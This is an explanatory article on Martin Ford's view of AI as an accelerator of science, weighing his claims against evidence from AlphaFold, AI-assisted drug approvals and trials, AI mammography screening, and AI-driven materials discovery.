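# Martin Ford on AI as an accelerator of science and medicine

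## Who is Martin Ford, and why does he expect AI to speed up science?

Martin Ford is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), robots and their effects on the economy. He is best known for warning that machines will take over so much routine work that many people will struggle to earn a living. He also argues, more hopefully, that the greatest benefit of AI will be faster innovation in medicine, materials and scientific research. He makes this argument mainly in his book *Rule of the Robots* (2021), though parts of it are older.

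### Career and books

Ford earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Michigan, worked as an engineer for about four years, and then earned a business degree at the University of California, Los Angeles. After that he started a small software company in Silicon Valley. In the ModernCTO podcast interview *Confronting the Jobless Future with Martin Ford*, he dates his interest in the economics of AI to the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

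Ford self-published his first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). It did well enough that he sought a literary agent, and by his own account he emailed about a hundred before one took him on. *Rise of the Robots* followed in 2015, became a bestseller and won the Financial Times and McKinsey award for business book of the year. It is about technological unemployment, the lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply than people. Ford updated it for a new edition in June 2026, adding material on recent robotics and on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

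For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs, most of them for an hour or more, and published the conversations. *Rule of the Robots* came three years later and draws on those contacts. Ford also helped design a stock index of AI and robotics companies, on which he advises the French bank Société Générale.

Ford is neither a biologist nor an AI researcher. When he writes about proteins or drugs, he reports what specialists have found and adds his own judgment about where it will lead, which is the part that needs testing.

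### The kind of AI he means

Most of what Ford describes relies on deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks are software made of simple connected units that very roughly imitate brain cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. In the most common form of training, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backward through the layers to find which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly. After thousands or millions of examples, the network can handle cases that were not in its training data, using rules that no programmer wrote.

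The basic idea goes back at least to the 1950s. Ford puts the turning point in 2012, when graduate students of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then, computers were fast enough and data plentiful enough for the idea to work.

Ford separates narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a human can. In the interview *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford* (FUTURES Podcast, February 2022), he said that only narrow AI existed and that AGI was at least decades away. The distinction is less clear now that a single language model can write, translate and program. But his case for faster science never depended on AGI. BCG Henderson Institute's *Rule of the Robots with Martin Ford* summarizes his expectation as an "explosion of specific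 applications". A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would be one such application.

### From urgent problems to a general tool

Ford's argument starts with the problems that need innovation. When the FUTURES Podcast asked him where AI mattered most, he said he had "the most hope about" its ability to accelerate innovation. Climate change calls for new sources of clean energy and new materials, and the next pandemic will call for a better response than the last one. He thinks global poverty, too, can be solved only with a great deal of invention. He added that solving such problems without AI would be very difficult.

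Ford thinks AI could speed up research in many fields at once, because research consists largely of solving problems and AI puts intelligence itself into a machine that people can use on almost any problem. A better battery, by comparison, solves only the problem of storing power. His leading example is AlphaFold, a system from the Google-owned company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. He expects it to help with drug discovery, the stage before human trials in which researchers choose a biological target and look for a molecule that acts on it.

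Ford argues that cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, can bring AI to the people who could use it. He compares it to power lines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell AI this way, which pushes down the price. They also build software that lets a business use AI without hiring someone with a doctorate in computer science. If that continues, a small laboratory could use AI much as it uses electricity.

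Ford describes the result as an amplifier of human intelligence and creativity. In the same interview, he lists scientists doing creative work among the people whose jobs are relatively safe. Hachette, the publisher of *Rule of the Robots*, goes further in its description of the book, describing machines that do advanced science and solve problems humans cannot. Ford's remarks in the interview fit better with a machine that solves one hard step for a scientist than with one that does the science itself.

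He is also wary of hype, and offers a rule of thumb for spotting it. AI advances quickly in controlled, predictable environments, such as warehouses, and slowly in unpredictable ones, such as public roads. Ford uses this rule to explain why self-driving cars disappointed people. Applied to science, the rule suggests a limit to his argument, because AI would help much more with research done on a computer, on a well-defined question with plenty of data, than with testing a drug in sick people.

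### What he heard in 2018

Ford held this hope before AlphaFold produced the results that made it famous. The journalist Jordan French interviewed him for *There's A Bigger Problem Than AI, According to this Artificial Intelligence Expert* when Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* was new. French asked which major AI innovations were close, and Ford put breakthroughs in science and medicine first, ahead of better voice assistants and self-driving cars. He named DeepMind's work on protein folding and said it would matter for new drugs.

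Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had told Ford in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* that the company was working on protein folding, and that similar methods might help with materials design, drug discovery and chemistry. Hassabis hoped for faster breakthroughs in some fundamental areas of science within ten years. He also said he would be quite pessimistic about the world if AI were not on the way, because problems such as climate change and Alzheimer's disease were outpacing the effort and coordination available to solve them. Ford's later argument is very similar, but Hassabis was describing the purpose of his own company, so his agreement with Ford is not independent support.

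Daphne Koller gave Ford something more concrete. Koller, a computer scientist, had just founded insitro, a company that applies machine learning to drug discovery, and she explained why the industry needed help:

- Only around 5% of drugs that entered clinical trials succeeded.
- Developing one new drug cost an estimated $2.5 billion or more, once the cost of the failures was included.
- The return on investment had been falling year after year, and some analyses had it reaching zero before 2020.

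One explanation she offered was that researchers had already found most of the easy targets, where a single drug has a large effect on many people. The remaining drugs would tend to help smaller groups of patients, who are harder to identify, and companies would have to recover the same high costs from fewer sales. Koller hoped that machine learning could find patterns in biological data sets, which had grown from a few dozen samples to hundreds of thousands of people. She too was describing her own business, but the problem she identified is specific and shows what a slowdown in innovation looks like within one field.

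### Has innovation really slowed?

Ford's argument from need is much stronger if invention is not already accelerating without AI, and several economists argued during the 2010s that it was slowing. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who later endorsed *Rule of the Robots*, published *The Great Stagnation* in 2011. He held that the United States had grown for two centuries on "low-hanging fruit" such as abundant land, immigrant labor, wider schooling and the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and had nearly used it up (Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). In a later paper, Cowen and a co-author place this argument alongside the work of Robert Gordon, whose history of American growth since the nineteenth century made a similar case at length.

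Productivity figures from the period fit their account. MIT Technology Review reported research by the economist John Fernald, who traced the American slowdown to about 2004. He found that productivity growth over the most recent five years had been close to the slowest in records going back to the late 1800s. Eichengreen (2017), in *Two Myths About Automation*, described total factor productivity as stagnant since 2005 across the advanced economies. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a rough gauge of technical progress.

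The evidence that bears most directly on Ford concerns research itself. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers climbs while growth stays level, each researcher must be contributing less. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they found research effort rising substantially across a wide range of industries while research productivity fell sharply. In their best-known case, computer chips, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy overall halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant.

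In *Rule of the Robots*, Ford also writes that gains in raw computing speed have become less reliable as circuits shrink toward the size of atoms. But he sees an advantage in this, because it forced engineers to stop refining the same chip designs and invent new ones, many of them suited to deep learning.

The main objection to the stagnation thesis is that productivity statistics may miss innovation. They record the market value of what an economy produces, and they measure free services and new kinds of goods badly. If they miss more over time, innovation could be advancing quickly while the figures barely move. Fernald answered in the MIT Technology Review report that even generous allowances for digital services would not make up for the lack of broader technological progress. Critics of the thesis also point out that a slow decade doesn't prove that future progress will be slow, and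 they seem clearly right about this.

The measurement complaint applies less to the research-productivity finding, at least where that finding relies on counts of physical things such as components on a chip. The finding is also narrower than the word "slowdown" suggests, because chips kept improving for decades but each improvement took more people. This is arguably the best evidence for Ford's premise, since a tool that made each researcher more productive would address that problem.

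It is uncertain whether AI will be that tool. A guest on a podcast from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, noted that the personal computer and the web were very powerful technologies, yet they were followed by only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States. Research productivity, by most estimates, declined. He suspected that institutions had failed to adapt. Ford would presumably reply that older computers only carried out instructions, whereas deep learning finds solutions that nobody programmed. That difference is real, but it doesn't make institutions adapt faster.

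### The comparison with electricity

Ford sums this up by saying that AI will become "the electricity of intelligence", a utility that everything draws on. He had already called AI a utility "not unlike electricity" in the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, and he repeated the comparison in RNZ's *Martin Ford the technology set to change our lives* (2023). According to Garbarino's review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us* (2022), it is also the central claim of *Rule of the Robots*, and Ford states it in the chapter on disappearing jobs. His hope for science and his fear for jobs therefore rest on the same premise, that AI can reach every laboratory and every office.

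The comparison rests on the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, one that changes nearly every industry. Diana (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything*, gives three marks of such a technology: it is pervasive, it improves over time, and it leads to further inventions. The third matters most for science.

The science writer Brian Clegg liked much of *Rule of the Robots* but not its comparison of AI to electricity. In his review, he objects that electricity can power anything, while AI only manipulates information. He thinks the electric motor or the silicon chip would be a fairer comparison. He also argues that AI can hardly be the next electricity because it runs on electricity itself.

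Ford's comments on the FUTURES Podcast offer a fair answer to the point about power. His comparison is about reach and dependence. A power cut disrupts everyone, and he expects people to rely on AI to the same degree one day. A technology can depend on an older one and still become indispensable, as electricity did when power stations ran on coal and steam. Clegg's preferred comparison, the silicon chip, would still make AI a general-purpose technology, because the chip also changed nearly every industry. His other objection is harder to answer, because much of science involves more than information. Researchers still have to grow the cells, make the compound and wait to see whether the patients recover, and AI speeds up those steps only indirectly.

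Ford concedes another flaw in comparing AI to electricity. According to IET's *Book review Rule of the Robots by Martin Ford*, he admits that people everywhere regard electricity as a good thing, but do not say the same of algorithms that can invade their privacy or take their jobs.

The benefits may also be slow to arrive, as they were with electricity. Ford told ModernCTO that factories once ran all their machinery from a central steam engine, through pulleys and levers. When electricity came, owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. Much later, they gave each machine its own motor, which turned out to be more efficient. Ford expects a similar lag while organizations work out how to use AI, and in that undated interview he thought its main effect on productivity was still to come. This is plausible, but it makes his forecast harder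 to test, because a believer can attribute any missing benefit to the lag. A fairer test is to check how far each of the specific advances he named has progressed.

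## What did AlphaFold change, and has AI produced new medicines?

Ford's leading example is DeepMind's AlphaFold. He told the FUTURES Podcast that scientists had spent 50 years trying to work out how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold had "solved this problem, essentially". He expected "enormous implications" for medicine and drug discovery, and said AI was already bringing breakthroughs in the search for new drugs, though he named no drug. His claim about proteins has held up well, but his claim about medicine is harder to judge because a drug goes through years of human trials before anyone knows whether it works.

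### Why a protein's shape matters

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A gene sets their order, and the finished chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Many proteins have a pocket where another molecule fits, and many drugs work by blocking that pocket. The British magazine Prospect gives the example of HIV drugs that block proteins the virus needs to copy itself. A chemist who knows the shape of the pocket has a better idea of which molecules might fit.

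Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers often have to get the protein to form a crystal and then fire X-rays at it. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote that the structures of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of protein sequences. Their paper describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous.

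### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape

The user supplies the protein's sequence of amino acids, and the software does the rest:

1. It searches databases for similar sequences, many of them from other species, and lines them up. These contain clues about the shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close together.
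2. It sets up two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, describing how the two relate in space.
3. A neural network called the Evoformer updates both tables through 48 successive blocks, using each table to correct the other. Some of these updates work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
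4. A second network, the structure module, turns the tables into positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and then moves and rotates them step by step. At this stage the pieces don't have to join up properly, which lets the network correct one part of the protein without disturbing the others.
5. The software feeds the result back through both networks several times.
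6. The output is a set of coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid.

Some proteins need much more of this refinement than others. Jumper and colleagues tracked the network's intermediate predictions for two proteins. One had roughly the right shape early on, while the other, Orf8, changed several times and settled only near the end.

The network learned from structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work that few other fields can match. DeepMind then used the trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on the experimental and predicted structures together. This improved accuracy considerably.

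### How accurate is it?

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, but not yet released, so no team can look up the answer. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically have three weeks to submit their predictions, and the proteins are harder than average.

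AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 angstroms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Its typical error was therefore smaller than a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 angstroms wide. This measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. AlphaFold 2's summed score in the contest was 244.0 and the second team's was 92.1, according to the 2025 review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

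AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains added to the archive after the training data cutoff, and the median error was 1.46 angstroms.

So Ford's "essentially" is fair if the problem is predicting a protein's finished shape, the part of the folding problem that Jumper and colleagues claim to have addressed. Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery chemist, points out in Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a chain folds as it does. He adds that the system can't handle disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape. The lack of a fixed shape seems essential to what some of these proteins do.

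DeepMind made its predicted protein structures public. The blog post *How DeepMind Achieved Its Protein Folding Triumph* reports that it had predicted 350,000 structures by the summer of 2021 and around 200 million by July 2022. ICR, a cancer research institute in London, said the predictions covered almost 99% of human proteins. A biologist can now look up a likely shape for nearly any protein in minutes. Confidence scores show which parts of the shape are less certain, but only an experiment can confirm it.

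### Lowe's objection

Lowe admires AlphaFold but thinks press coverage about a revolution in drug discovery was overblown. His main argument is that a missing protein structure very rarely holds up a drug project. Chemists guide a project with assays, laboratory tests of what a compound does to the pure protein or to living cells. If the results improve with each new compound, the project can go ahead even if nobody knows the structure. If they don't, a structure may or may not suggest what to make next.

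Later, chemists also have to learn how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is toxic, and they can't learn any of this from the protein's shape. Human trials follow, and Lowe puts their failure rate at 85%. In 2018, Daphne Koller gave Ford an even more pessimistic figure, a success rate of around 5%. Lowe says drugs fail in trials because researchers picked the wrong target or because the drug does something nobody anticipated. Even a perfectly accurate protein structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

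Lowe also pointed out that proteins shift, sometimes dramatically, when a drug molecule binds to them, and that AlphaFold 2 could not predict the change. He doubted this could be fixed quickly, because researchers had too few structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, and the number of possible molecules is practically infinite.

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have since worked on this problem. Hassabis launched Isomorphic in 2021 to build on AlphaFold 2. In his launch statement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he said that AI methods had become powerful enough for real scientific problems, and he called biological and medical research one of their most important uses. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins interact with drug molecules. Isomorphic's chief AI officer, Max Jaderberg, discussed this use on the podcast StarTalk. Better predictions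 of binding should help chemists find good molecules sooner, but they still have to know which protein to target.

Koller's company, insitro, works on that question. In an interview for Microsoft, Koller described using machine learning to find targets for complex diseases such as ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The drug company AstraZeneca has signed a $1.5 billion partnership with insitro, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026).

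In reply, Koller largely accepts Lowe's diagnosis that choosing the target is the hard part. AI may well help with that, but it would take a different kind of system than AlphaFold. Henderson (2026), in *AlphaFold in drug discovery*, ranks AlphaFold as the most significant tool in structural biology in a generation, but he is much less sure that it has changed drug discovery on the same scale.

### An illustration: faster discovery or fewer failures

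A simple calculation, using round numbers for illustration, shows why the failure rate matters so much. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, including 5 years for discovery, and 1 in 20 candidates entering trials succeeds, as Koller estimated.

| | Years per drug | Candidates tested per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 20 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 9.5 | 20 |
| Twice as many candidates succeed | 12 | 10 |

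Halving the discovery time saves 2.5 years, or about a fifth of the total. Patients get the drug sooner, but the company still pays for 19 failures. Doubling the success rate halves the number of candidates the company must test for each approval, though it saves no time on any one drug. Failures account for much of the cost of a new drug, so doubling the success rate would probably do more than faster discovery to increase the number of new medicines.

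So far, AI companies have better evidence for the first improvement. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company that uses generative AI, reports taking an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for preclinical development, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. That would save one to three years per drug. The figure is the company's own, and the baseline is uncertain because *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review from October 2026, puts it at 3 to 5 years.

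### Has any regulator approved an AI-discovered drug?

China has conditionally approved one drug that researchers found with the help of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet fully approved any, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on November 18.

The Chinese drug is Mprosevir, a tablet for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19. A team at Westlake University in Hangzhou screened a library of 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag, down to just over 100. Making and testing each one would have taken a lot of work. According to People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026), an AI model cut the list to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. The team spent the next two years improving the best one, feeding laboratory results back into the model and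 using its predictions to plan the next round of experiments.

The process from discovery to the end of clinical trials took three and a half years. That is very fast, probably partly because mild COVID-19 runs its course in days or weeks, so researchers can measure recovery quickly. The phase 3 trial was still large, with a planned enrollment of 1,350 people, according to the registry data on MedPath's *Mprosevir* page.

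Liu (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, explains that Mprosevir blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. AI did not find this target, which was already popular for COVID-19 drugs. Huang Jing, a Westlake professor who worked on the drug, told Liu that AI was clearly cutting costs and raising efficiency but had not yet transformed drug development as a whole. Huang added that companies often use it for only one early step in the process.

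In the United States, the drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an existing drug that acts on the same protein, in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

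It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus too aimed at a known target. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The industry has no agreed definition of an AI drug, so companies can use the label whether AI helped with one step or all of them.

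### Rentosertib, the most complete test so far

Insilico's rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. Insilico's software searched genetic and other biological data from scarred tissue, along with papers and patents, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK as a promising target. A second program generated molecules to block it. The team took about 18 months to go from target to preclinical candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy people. Insilico's chemists also used an experimentally determined crystal structure of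 TNIK, so rentosertib is better evidence for AI drug discovery in general than for AlphaFold.

The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. The *TechBio 3.0* review puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 milliliters.

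This is a promising result from a very small trial. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the approved drugs. The researchers listed the small groups, the short follow-up and the fact that all the patients lived in China as limitations. With so few people in each group, a handful of unusual patients could shift the average considerably.

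A much better test is under way. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial should enroll 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure will be how fast lung capacity declines over a year, according to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, so the time Insilico saved in the laboratory now matters less than the length of the trial.

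### Failures and success rates

Among other candidates, Exscientia has stopped work on its cancer drug EXS-21546, and BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug BEN-2293 has failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also includes VRG50635, an ALS candidate that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got beyond an early trial. Koller hopes machine learning will find better targets for ALS, among other diseases, and Verge's failure suggests how difficult that will be.

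Most drugs fail, however, so a few failures don't show that AI is doing badly compared with the usual success rates. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6% or 7%, close to Koller's estimate.

Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last in later trials. Buntz puts their phase 2 success rate at about 40%, which he describes as roughly the same as for conventional drugs. Too few have finished phase 3 to give a meaningful rate. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimized with AI, has also reached phase 3, but its main results are due in late 2028 at the earliest.

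These numbers are small, but they fit Lowe's argument. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a compound is safe and how the body handles it. Both depend heavily on chemistry, and AI has helped chemists choose better molecules. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has not yet shown an advantage there. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will therefore be more informative than another success against a familiar target.

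## Has AI sped up diagnosis, materials science and research itself?

Ford's hopes for AI go beyond new drugs. *Rule of the Robots* also covers software that reads medical scans, and he told the FUTURES Podcast that AI would help create new materials and "breakthrough sources of clean energy". AI has since made real progress with scans and some with materials. Its most impressive results have been in mathematics, which he didn't mention in that interview.

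### Reading medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than they would within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Ford's book came out just as the five years ended. According to a review reproduced on the book site Bookends, Ford notes that the forecast had not come true, because AI could not draw on information from sources such as clinical notes. But Garbarino, who reviewed the book for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote that companies such as Qure.ai and Lunit could make diagnoses with "flawless accuracy", eliminating the jobs of radiologists. Ford may well discuss both the companies and the failed forecast, but Garbarino's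 claim was too strong in 2022 and still is.

The best evidence on AI and scans comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this method detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

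Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for almost 106,000 women, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one method or the other:

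| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The university describes the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. The higher share of cancers caught is less likely to be chance. Overall, screening with AI was at least about as good as the standard method and took far less of the radiologists' time.

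The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Screening suits AI because the images are standardized and the question is always the same, which fits Ford's rule that AI advances fastest in controlled environments. Screening also depends much less on clinical notes than working out why a patient in intensive care has a fever.

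Even so, conditions vary between clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. These rates are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, leaving more time for cancers to appear. The researchers then ran the software at 12 working sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the score for flagging a scan needed resetting.

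### Why hospitals still want radiologists

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have also passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since he made it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis.

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The government insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it's unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumor. Meanwhile, an aging population needs more scans. Ford's book said AI couldn't use clinical notes, but that obstacle matters less now that language models can read them. The other obstacles remain, and better software won't remove most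 of them.

Reading scans faster does little for patients who are still waiting to be scanned, and scanning requires radiologic technologists, who operate the X-ray machines and scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size.

### How AI proposes a new crystal

Ford's hope for clean energy depends partly on materials, because batteries and solar cells need crystals with particular properties. The largest AI search for new crystals so far is DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe. In its main form it works like this:

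1. Software takes known crystals and swaps some of their elements for others. This produced more than a billion candidates.
2. A neural network, trained at first on about 69,000 materials, predicts the energy of each candidate. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other materials containing the same elements has lower energy.
3. A much slower physics calculation checks the most promising candidates.
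4. The results go back into the training data, and the cycle starts again.

At the start, fewer than 6% of the network's candidates passed the physics check. After six rounds, more than 80% did. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable against earlier databases. Many were not stable when compared with one another, so the final list had 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 known before. They include 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough to be useful in batteries.

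The crystals are "stable" according to a calculation, which doesn't show how to make them or whether they would be useful. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the predictions are realistic. But those researchers weren't following GNoME's suggestions, so this isn't evidence that AI sped up their work. Materials chemists who examined the list were disappointed to find very little that was new, believable and useful at once.

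### A robotic laboratory tests the candidates

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, aims to close the gap between prediction and experiment. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, explain how it makes a predicted crystal. Software trained on more than 33,000 published procedures chooses the starting powders by analogy with similar materials. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Neural networks then compare the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target crystal. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program identifies which intermediate reactions caused the problem and suggests different ingredients.

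The laboratory ran for 17 days and was first reported to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, figures that the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that it had discovered no new materials. Much of their criticism concerned disorder, which occurs when different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. This is common in real crystals, but the databases describe crystals in which every element has a fixed place. A prediction can therefore look new when it is an ordered description of a known compound.

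In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57. They also said they had meant that the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science".

The A-Lab is still a considerable feat of automation. It carried out 353 experiments with little human help, though only about 30% of its recipes produced the target. Of the 17 compounds it clearly failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which chemists do routinely but the robots could not do.

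The dispute about novelty has continued with newer systems. Juelsholt (2026), cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), reports that Microsoft's crystal generator MatterGen predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

Making the materials remains the bottleneck. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outnumber laboratory syntheses by orders of magnitude, and automation has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. One difficulty is that published papers often leave out details that determine whether a synthesis works, so AI can't learn them from the literature.

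Automated laboratories have had clearer success in improving materials that scientists already know. One system, SPINBOT, adjusted ten settings in preparing solar cells made from perovskites, a promising family of crystals. The cells reached efficiencies above 23%, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. This progress is more modest than Ford's "breakthrough sources", but it is useful for clean energy.

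*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) should carry no weight in judging Ford's argument, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in it that researchers at a large American company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. The paper had attracted wide attention as apparent direct evidence that AI made materials scientists much more productive.

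### Ford's doubts about scaling

Ford was more cautious about AI itself than about its benefits. In "Warning Signs", a section of *Rule of the Robots* reprinted in IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the main engine of progress in AI, training larger networks on more data with more computing power, was "beginning to sputter out". He cited an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power behind leading projects doubled about every 3.4 months. He also quoted Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said nobody could afford a single experiment costing nine or ten figures.

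Ford thought the deeper problem was brittleness, the tendency of AI to fail when its input changes slightly. His example was a DeepMind system that played the video game Breakout better than people. When researchers at the robotics company Vicarious moved the paddle up a few pixels, the system's performance collapsed. Ford concluded that the network had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle as an object. He thought more layers, faster hardware and more data were very unlikely ever to produce that kind of understanding, and that "more fundamental innovations" would have to come first.

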